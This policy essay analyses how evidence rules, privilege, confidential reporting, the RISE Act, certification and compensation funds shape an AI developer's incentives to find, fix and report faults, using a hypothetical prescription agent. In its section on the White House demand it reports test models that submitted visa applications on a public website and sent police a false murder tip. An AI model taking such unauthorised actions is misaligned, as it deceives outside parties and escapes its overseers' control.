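American juries often don't hear that a company repaired its product after an accident. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars evidence of a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, if the claimant offers it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A judge may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the company disputes this. The drafters' notes in the 2010 edition of the rules justify the exclusion partly on the ground that a repair isn't an admission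 of fault, but mainly as a way to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

If the prescription agent injured a patient in May and its developer added a date check in June, the patient couldn't use the June repair to prove a defect. But the rule covers only repairs made after the injury. If one clinic kept the old version until August, a patient injured there in July could tell the jury about the June repair. Minnesota courts treat design changes made before an accident this way, according to notes published by the state's legislature. A developer that can update every clinic at once avoids the problem.

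The rule also doesn't cover the test that found the fault. According to a textbook section, *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, the rule covers changes to designs, warnings and company policies, but generally not reviews or studies after an accident. It therefore makes fixing a known fault less risky for a developer, but does little to make finding one less risky.

Telling customers about a fault can be risky too. Texas Rule of Evidence 407 makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible to prove the defect. A developer that updates its agent without telling the clinics that use it creates no such evidence.

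Courts disagree about whether to exclude evidence of later product changes that are unrelated to the claimant's injury. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) compares two medical-device cases. In one, a woman lost most of a toe after wearing a cooling device continuously, and the manufacturer later warned against using it for more than 12 hours a day. A federal appeals court excluded the new warning and held that the company's motive didn't matter. In the other, about a hernia implant, a federal judge in Ohio required a causal link between the injury and the later change before excluding it. Developers change software constantly and for many reasons, so whether a change can be used as evidence against them could depend on which court hears the case.

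*Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, discusses companies that make a repair without knowing that anyone has been hurt, as often happens with hidden faults. Arizona's Supreme Court held in 2010 that the rule still applies in such cases, because fear of unknown claimants can also discourage repairs.

Experiments suggest that the rule protects defendants. JD Supra's *If It Ain't Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care* describes a study in which nearly 1,000 mock jurors considered an accident on a staircase or a snowboard. They found the defendant liable significantly more often when they learned of a later repair. The Civil Jury Project's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* adds that jurors who learned of the snowboard's redesign awarded lower net damages, perhaps because the redesign made the company look more responsible. The staircase case showed no such effect.

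Companies might make most repairs even without the rule. *The Exploding Pinto*, a casebook problem from Harvard Wiki, asks whether the threat of future lawsuits is enough to make them do so, since a company's failure to change a design it knows may be dangerous can be evidence of gross negligence.

### Reviews that go through lawyers

A developer can instead ask its lawyers to commission the tests. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A patient's lawyer could ask an engineer under oath whether the agent uses old results, but couldn't demand the engineer's memo to the company's lawyers.

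Routine safety work gets much less protection. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's safety reviews from disclosure, reasoning that companies hold such reviews anyway to avoid accidents. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

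Efforts to keep privilege can also get in the way of repairs. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in responding to data breaches and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to put recommendations in writing, and sometimes not to write a final report (*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023). Engineers who never see the findings can't act on them. Privilege also continues if the company repairs nothing, so it can hide both the discovery of a fault and the decision not to fix it.

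### Confidential reports in hospitals and aviation

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets clinics and hospitals send reports of errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which pool them and look for patterns. Claimants generally can't obtain the reports or the analysis. Since 2016 federal law has also treated developers of health information technology as providers for some of this work, so the prescription agent's developer might qualify for the same protection.

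If nurses at several clinics reported old laboratory results, the organisation might notice that each case followed a laboratory outage. But the Act wouldn't require the developer to repair the agent or the clinics to tell their patients. The secrecy also has limits. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the Act to withhold reports that state law required it to make.

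The evidence for these organisations is mostly opinion. The US health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with one, and that 80% of those hospitals thought its feedback had helped prevent later events. An earlier study by the same office found that hospitals' own reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Confidentiality doesn't solve this problem when staff don't recognise an event as something to report, which was often the case.

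Aviation's system grew out of an accident that a shared report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over in 1976. Its analysts read each report and may call the reporter with questions. They remove identifying details before the report enters a database, and NASA sends alerts about hazards. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty. This protection doesn't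 cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the past five years.

NASA has received more than two million voluntary reports. These reports can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt, but nobody can calculate accident rates from them, because pilots choose what to report. An industry and government safety team says that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Voluntary reports, better warning equipment and better training all contributed, so the reports' share of the improvement is unknown.

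### Researchers outside the company

Outside researchers can find faults that a developer never looked for, but they risk breaking hacking laws or the company's terms of use. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing or states from prosecuting. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Later that year US copyright officials refused to create an exemption for research into whether generative AI is biased or otherwise untrustworthy.

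Security researchers often give companies a deadline to repair a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero has traditionally published flaws 90 days after reporting them, even if the company hasn't repaired them. Between 2018 and 2021, the average time companies took to repair flaws reported by Project Zero fell from about 80 days to 52. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that publishing a flaw makes a company about two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

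Both findings are about how fast companies repair flaws, not how early anyone finds them. Publishing an unrepaired security flaw can also help attackers. That danger is much smaller for the prescription agent's timeout fault, and publishing it would let clinics start checking dates. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead calls for a voluntary clearing house to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair, but it isn't aimed at an agent's bad decisions.

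### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the US Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would give AI developers immunity for errors their products make when licensed professionals use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish two documents before release and keep them up to date. The model card describes the product's training data, evaluation, limits and safeguards, and the model specification contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. Developers could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would also have to tell professionals about known failure modes.

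The bill combines the product and professional framings. The developer's duty resembles product labelling, while the professional's duty of care covers what happens to the client. Similarly, under American drug law, the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor. Senator Lummis's office, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), argues that the bill doesn't grant blanket immunity and that professionals must verify a system's output and stand behind their advice.

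The agent that renews prescriptions by itself would probably fall outside the bill, which requires a professional who exercises independent judgement. Adding a screen on which a nurse practitioner approves each renewal might bring it within the immunity. The developer would then pay for none of the harm from an unknown fault, so it would have no financial reason to run even the $0.05m test aimed at timeouts. The clinic would pay for the harm instead, although it couldn't easily simulate a failed laboratory request.

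If the developer did find the fault, it would have 30 days to update its documents. At 2 million renewals a year, the agent would injure about eight patients in that time. The developer would lose its immunity only for later harm caused by the missing update, and the bill never requires it to repair the fault. This nearly removes the knowledge penalty, because publishing a sentence about timeouts takes almost no effort. The exception for recklessness might still apply to a developer that published the sentence and left the fault in place for years, but a court would have to decide.

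The immunity would also cover claims by outsiders who would never have seen the model card, such as a driver hit by a wrongly medicated patient. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Certification or compulsory reporting

California's SB 813 would make immunity depend on an audit. Haykel, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, analyses the May 2025 version, under which the state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The certifiers would have to publish yearly reports on the remaining risks.

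Haykel identifies several weaknesses in the scheme. Certifiers need customers, so they might compete by being lenient. An audit could be out of date within weeks. The attorney general could close a bad certifier, but might lack the expertise to recognise one. Developers could also stay out, and the weakest developers have the most reason to do so. More basically, Haykel doubts that the science of AI reliability is mature enough to justify immunity.

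Haykel also considers narrower protections. One would cap the damages a certified developer could owe. If the cap were $1m and the prescription agent's developer expected to pay all of it for an undiscovered fault, it would buy the targeted test but not the $0.4m broad test, which is worth buying only when at least $2.17m is at stake. Another would protect the developer only against customers who had signed a contract with it, so the clinic would lose its claim but the patient and the driver would keep theirs.

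Compulsory incident reporting can reveal failures that no auditor thought to test for, but only after they have happened. Haykel adds that the data would help insurers and compensation funds set prices. Existing duties mostly concern extreme events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), for example, wouldn't require a developer to report an old laboratory result. It requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

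If developers have to report faults only once they discover them, they have an incentive not to monitor their agents, as makers of medical devices do under the same kind of rule. Certification could counter that incentive by requiring monitoring, and certifiers could use incident reports to decide what to test next.

### The White House demand

The Trump administration moved towards compulsory reporting in October 2026. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

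The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force stated that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The Force called the process "not optional" but specified no penalty. It also told Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public, and to help those harmed.

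The demand requires repair but doesn't protect the report, which makes it almost the reverse of the RISE Act. It could even weaken an existing protection, the rule that excludes evidence of later repairs. According to Understanding Evidence's *§ 13.06 Required Remedial Measures*, some courts don't apply that rule when a public authority ordered the repair, because the company needed no encouragement to make it. Those courts may still exclude the evidence as irrelevant or unfair.

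Congress has been asking what companies knew. In a follow-up letter about earlier incidents, Representative Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The first question is harder for a company that watched closely, but the questions about logs put pressure on companies that didn't watch at all.

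The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of its leaders is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other problems. In December six companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

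### Disclosure without repair

Critics of protected reporting fear that companies will report a fault to gain protection and then leave it in place. Southwest Airlines did something close to this in March 2007, when it told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme lets a company avoid a fine if it stops the violation at once and agrees to a lasting remedy. But Southwest made another 1,451 flights with the aircraft before completing the inspections, which found cracks in six of the planes. An FAA supervisor had let the flights continue, and two of the agency's inspectors exposed the matter. Southwest later paid $7.5m.

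The programme's terms already required action, so better terms alone would not have prevented this. Someone other than the official who accepts the report needs to check the repair.

Critics also object that secrecy leaves victims unpaid. Suppose the prescription agent's developer finds the timeout fault after it has injured 50 patients, costing them $2.5m in total. If nobody tells the patients, they recover about 10% of that sum, and the developer pays half of what they recover, or $0.125m. If clinics told every patient and all of them won, the developer's half would be $1.25m. Secrecy makes it cheaper for the developer to look for the fault by keeping patients from claiming.

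### Protecting the report but not the failure to act

A compensation fund could separate paying victims from deciding what the developer owes. Haykel describes the American fund for oil spills, which pays victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then tries to recover the money. A similar fund for AI agents could pay patients quickly, then decide how much to recover from the developer based on how it had behaved.

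| What the developer did | Can claimants use its report? | Who pays the injured patients |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the fault and repaired it on time | No | The fund |
| Reported it but missed the deadline for repair | Yes | The fund, which recovers the money from the developer |
| Found it and told nobody | Yes, including internal records | The fund, which recovers the money and adds a penalty |
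| Never ran a standard test that would have found it | There is no report | The fund, which recovers the money from the developer |

Clinics would have to tell patients in every case. The deadline could also have two stages, because some faults in language models take months to repair. The developer would first have to make the agent safe, for example by stopping renewals after a failed laboratory request, which it could do within a day.

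Without the last row, a developer that bears 5% of the harm would still rather not know about a fault, even if its report stayed secret, because it expects an undiscovered fault to cost it $0.25m and a repair to cost $0.5m. With that row, suppose the fault has a 50% chance of coming to light after 50 injuries, through clinics or outside researchers, and that the fund would then recover $2.5m from a developer that hadn't tested. Before release, that developer's expected cost is about $0.49m. The targeted test lowers this to $0.19m, so the developer tests. The broad test would raise it to $0.54m, so the developer still wouldn't search for faults that nobody has identified.

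Haykel warns that nobody has the data to set contributions to a fund, that safe companies may stay out of a voluntary one, and that companies may test less when a shared pool pays for the harm. Charging developers who skip the standard tests for the harm they cause would reduce the last problem, but someone would have to keep the list of tests current. Protected reports could add to it. Once one developer reported the timeout fault, every other developer of a renewal agent would have to test for it.

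## The same failure under each set of rules

The prescription agent's developer would make different decisions about the timeout fault under a capped contract, product liability, device review and a professional licence. The fault, the $0.4m broad test and the $0.5m repair are the same in all four cases. As before, the developer's expected gain from the broad test is 24% of the amount by which its loss from an undiscovered fault exceeds the cost of the repair, minus the price of the test. The shares of harm and the chance of suspension used below are new assumptions.

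### Four sets of rules, one fault

If a liability cap limits the developer's share to 4% of the $5m of harm, an undiscovered fault costs it $0.2m. At that price it wouldn't pay for the repair even if somebody pointed out the fault for free, so it doesn't test.

Customers might pay more for a safer agent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build on a supplier's language model and bear some of the cost when it is unsafe. The supplier invests in safety because it can then charge those companies more. But the clinics' own liability for the timeout fault is so small that they wouldn't pay enough extra to cover the test, unless they care about more than money.

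Under product liability, we assume the developer pays every successful claim in full. If 50 of the 100 injured patients recover damages, the broad test brings the developer an expected gain of $0.08m. If 40 do, it brings a loss of $0.04m. At least 44 patients must recover damages for the test to bring a gain.

Legal costs lower the number of successful claims needed to make a developer test. Claims Journal's *Rand Study* (2005) reports that 42 cents of each dollar spent on American asbestos litigation reached claimants, 27 cents went to their lawyers and related costs, and 31 cents went to defence costs. In those proportions, a developer that pays $69 in compensation spends another $31 defending itself, so 30 successful claims would be enough.

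Even 30% is well above what hospitals have paid through malpractice insurance. *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* (Mello, Studdert and colleagues, 2007) examined 465 injuries at 24 hospitals in Utah and Colorado in 1992. The average hospital bore 22% of the cost of the injuries it caused, but that included treatment it couldn't bill for, which a software developer wouldn't have to provide. Malpractice premiums averaged $123 per admission, about 6% of the $2,013 in injury costs. Including doctors' own premiums would raise that figure. The 5% share assumed for the prescription agent is therefore closer to medical experience than 40% or 50%.

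Liability may still improve safety where claims get through. The Cato Institute's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* reports that medical devices introduced after lawsuits had fewer and less severe adverse events than earlier ones. The lawsuits also substantially slowed the introduction of new products.

Device review makes testing compulsory, so its value depends on whether the tests are worth their cost to society. The developer's own broad test saves society $1.08m on average and has an 80% chance of catching the fault. Required tests at the same price break even if their chance of catching it is about 30%. This assumes that the regulator refuses approval until the developer repairs the faults the tests find.

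Nobody has measured how often device review catches faults like this one. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that AI devices were most often recalled because of problems with how people used them. Tests of the software alone would probably miss many of those problems.

A full review also costs far more than one test. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies that put the average cost of the FDA's 510(k) route at $24m and the delay at ten months. The $1.08m saved on the timeout fault would cover less than 5% of the $24m, so the review would have to prevent a lot of other harm to justify its cost.

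For the licence, assume that malpractice claims cost the developer 5% of the harm and that an undiscovered fault has a 20% chance of causing a suspension, which would cost $10m, or two and a half years' revenue. The fault then costs the developer an expected $2.25m, and the developer gains just $0.02m from the broad test.

Medical boards seldom act that often. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?* gives rates of serious discipline for 2021–2023 that range from 0.17 per 1,000 licence holders in Indiana to 1.82 in Ohio. Most doctors do not deserve discipline, so a fairer comparison would count only dangerous ones. But even if 30% of Ohio's doctors had a dangerous habit and the board disciplined nobody else, the rate among them would be only 0.6%. At that rate, the developer would neither test nor repair the agent. A board could do better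 with an agent than with doctors, because the records of every renewal are in one place.

The $0.02m gain from the test would also disappear if the developer had to report a fault it had already repaired and the report brought even a 1% chance of suspension.

| Rules | Reason to test | Reason to repair | Reason to report | Cover for third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped contract | None | None, because leaving the fault costs only $0.2m | Only if the contract requires it | None under the contract |
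| Product liability | Enough if at least 44 of 100 victims recover in full | Enough if more than 10 recover | Weak, because a report helps claimants | Injury and property damage, but seldom lost money alone |
| Device review | Compulsory before sale | Strong before sale, if approval depends on it | A legal duty once the developer knows of serious harm or a dangerous malfunction | Fewer injuries, but no compensation |
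| Licence with malpractice claims | Barely enough, with a 20% chance of suspension | Strong, because leaving the fault costs $2.25m | Weak if a report can lead to suspension | Mostly for patients, and only sometimes for outsiders |

The regulator has less control over repairs after a device goes on sale. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls of AI devices, of which 108 were still open when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

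The last column matters most to someone like the driver hit by a wrongly medicated patient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a human who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the part that failed is not.

Several rows can apply at once. The European Union (2024) kept national claims based on contract or fault alongside its product liability directive. In Utah, Doctronic carries malpractice insurance and its patients can still sue. But according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The state has also excused the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request. So a patient who seems to have the protection in the licence row may end up closer to the contract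 row.

Nonalgorithmic adds that the company reports no adverse events. But the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received between January and September 2026, and a fault as rare as the prescription agent's would probably not show up in so few renewals.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The table below shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. For device review, it shows how effective the required tests must be, compared with the developer's own, to repay their cost to society. The other rows show the developer's expected gain or loss from buying the broad test.

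| Rules | Starting figures | Fault half as likely to exist (15%) | Harm doubled to $10m | Developer has only $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped contract, 4% share | −$0.40m | −$0.40m | −$0.40m | −$0.40m |
| Product liability, 40% share | −$0.04m | −$0.22m | +$0.44m | −$0.28m |
| Product liability, 50% share | +$0.08m | −$0.16m | +$0.68m | −$0.28m |
| Licence, 5% share and 20% chance of suspension | +$0.02m | −$0.19m | +$0.08m | +$0.02m |
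| Device review, effectiveness needed | 37% | 74% | 18% | 37% |

If the fault is half as likely to exist, neither product liability nor the licence leads the developer to test, even though society would still gain $0.14m from the test. Required tests would still happen, but to be worthwhile they would need to be nearly three-quarters as good as the developer's own.

If the trigger is rarer and the fault injures one patient in 40,000 instead of one in 20,000, the harm halves and the broad test's chance of finding the fault falls from 80% to about 55%. Society would then lose about $0.07m if a regulator required the test for this fault alone. The $0.05m test that forces a timeout would still save society about $0.43m, because it works however rarely timeouts hurt anyone.

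Doubling the harm makes product liability effective at either share, but under the capped contract the developer would pay at most $0.4m and still wouldn't repair the fault. At a 4% share, the harm would have to exceed $54m before the broad test paid for itself, and if the cap were fixed in dollars, the test might not pay for itself even then.

A developer with only $1m won't buy the broad test under product liability, whatever share the courts assign it. Evidence from medical devices fits this. Rogers compared device types whose rules the FDA had relaxed with similar types whose rules hadn't changed. When lower-risk devices no longer needed clearance, serious adverse events fell. Rogers attributes this partly to liability, because the makers had lost a legal defence that came with clearance. The improvement was concentrated among larger companies, which can't limit their losses through bankruptcy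 as easily as small ones. A later round of deregulation, after the defence had gone, had no detectable effect on safety.

The threat of suspension still works on the small developer because it takes away future income rather than existing assets. Owners who close a company to escape its debts can start another, but a board could refuse them a new licence. The threat works only if the developer expects to earn that income. If suspension would cost it only one year's revenue of $4m, the threat wouldn't be enough to make it test.

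*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit trails all serve to make companies bear more of the harm their agents cause. But these rules are not interchangeable for a developer with $1m, because a developer held strictly liable can't pay more than it has.

Compulsory insurance could give that developer a financial reason to test and repair its agent. At a 50% share, an insurer would expect to pay $0.75m for an untested agent and $0.15m for one that had passed the broad test or been repaired. It could therefore offer a discount of up to $0.6m for testing and repair that cost $0.52m on average. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that no-fault liability generally complements this kind of regulation by insurers.

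Under product liability, a subsidy of a little over $0.28m would also persuade the small developer to test. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* points out that subsidies raise safety investment and profits but need public money. Audits and fines don't need public money, but they reduce profits and might slow adoption.

### Required tests, strict liability and protected reporting

Shavell recommended using regulation and liability together, and protected reporting can be added to both. To show what each part contributes, suppose the agent may also have a unit fault, in which its language model occasionally misreads the unit of a laboratory result. Assume this fault is as likely to exist, as harmful and as expensive to repair as the timeout fault. The regulator knows about timeouts and requires the $0.05m test for them. Nobody has thought of the unit fault, so only the $0.4m broad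 test can find it. Each test has an 80% chance of finding its fault.

Without any of these rules, the developer bears 5% of the harm and tests for neither fault, and the two faults together cause an expected $3m of harm. The required test cuts the expected cost of the timeout fault from $1.5m to $0.47m, including the cost of the test, any repair and the harm from faults the test misses. The requirement works on any developer that wants to sell its agent, including one with few assets.

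Under strict liability, the developer pays the whole award to every patient who sues, which raises its share to 20%. The developer would now repair the unit fault if it happened to find it, but still wouldn't buy the broad test.

Protected reporting makes it more likely that a fault is exposed. Clinics and rival developers send reports to a shared body, claimants can't use a report against whoever sent it, and clinics must tell patients about any fault that is found. Assume a 50% chance that someone else's report exposes the unit fault, though too late to prevent the injuries, and that 80% of patients then sue. The developer's share is 80% if the fault is exposed and 20% if it isn't, so its expected share is 50%, which is enough for it to buy the broad test.

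| Rules in force | Timeout fault | Unit fault | Expected cost of both faults, including tests and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No test | No test | $3.00m |
| Required timeout test | Tested | No test | $1.97m |
| Required test and strict liability | Tested | No test, but repaired if found | $1.97m |
| All three | Tested | Tested | $1.29m |

Protected reporting would fail without strict liability, even though strict liability seems to add nothing in the third row. If only half of claimants won and the developer paid half of each award, reporting would raise the developer's share to just 12.5%.

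The legal protection matters because people who fear being sued may not report. Mello and colleagues warn of a similar problem in hospitals, where refusing to pay for the treatment of avoidable injuries might discourage staff from reporting them. If fear of lawsuits cut the chance of exposure from 50% to 20%, the developer's share would be 32% and the developer wouldn't buy the broad test. The chance of exposure has to be at least 39% for the developer to buy it.

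Exposure also has to come from somebody other than the developer, or the knowledge penalty returns.

Reports can also protect other developers' patients. Suppose nine rivals sell similar agents and each has only $1m, so strict liability can't make them buy the broad test. If the first developer finds the unit fault and reports it, the regulator can add a $0.05m test for that fault to the required list. That would cut the expected cost of the fault by $1.03m for each rival's agent, or about $9.3m in total.

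The regulator could instead require the broad test while renewal agents are new. Rogers found that relaxing review can raise risk when engineers are still discovering how a type of device fails, though it need not once the type is mature. But a developer with $1m would have to spend 90% of its money if the test found a fault and the developer had to pay for the repair.
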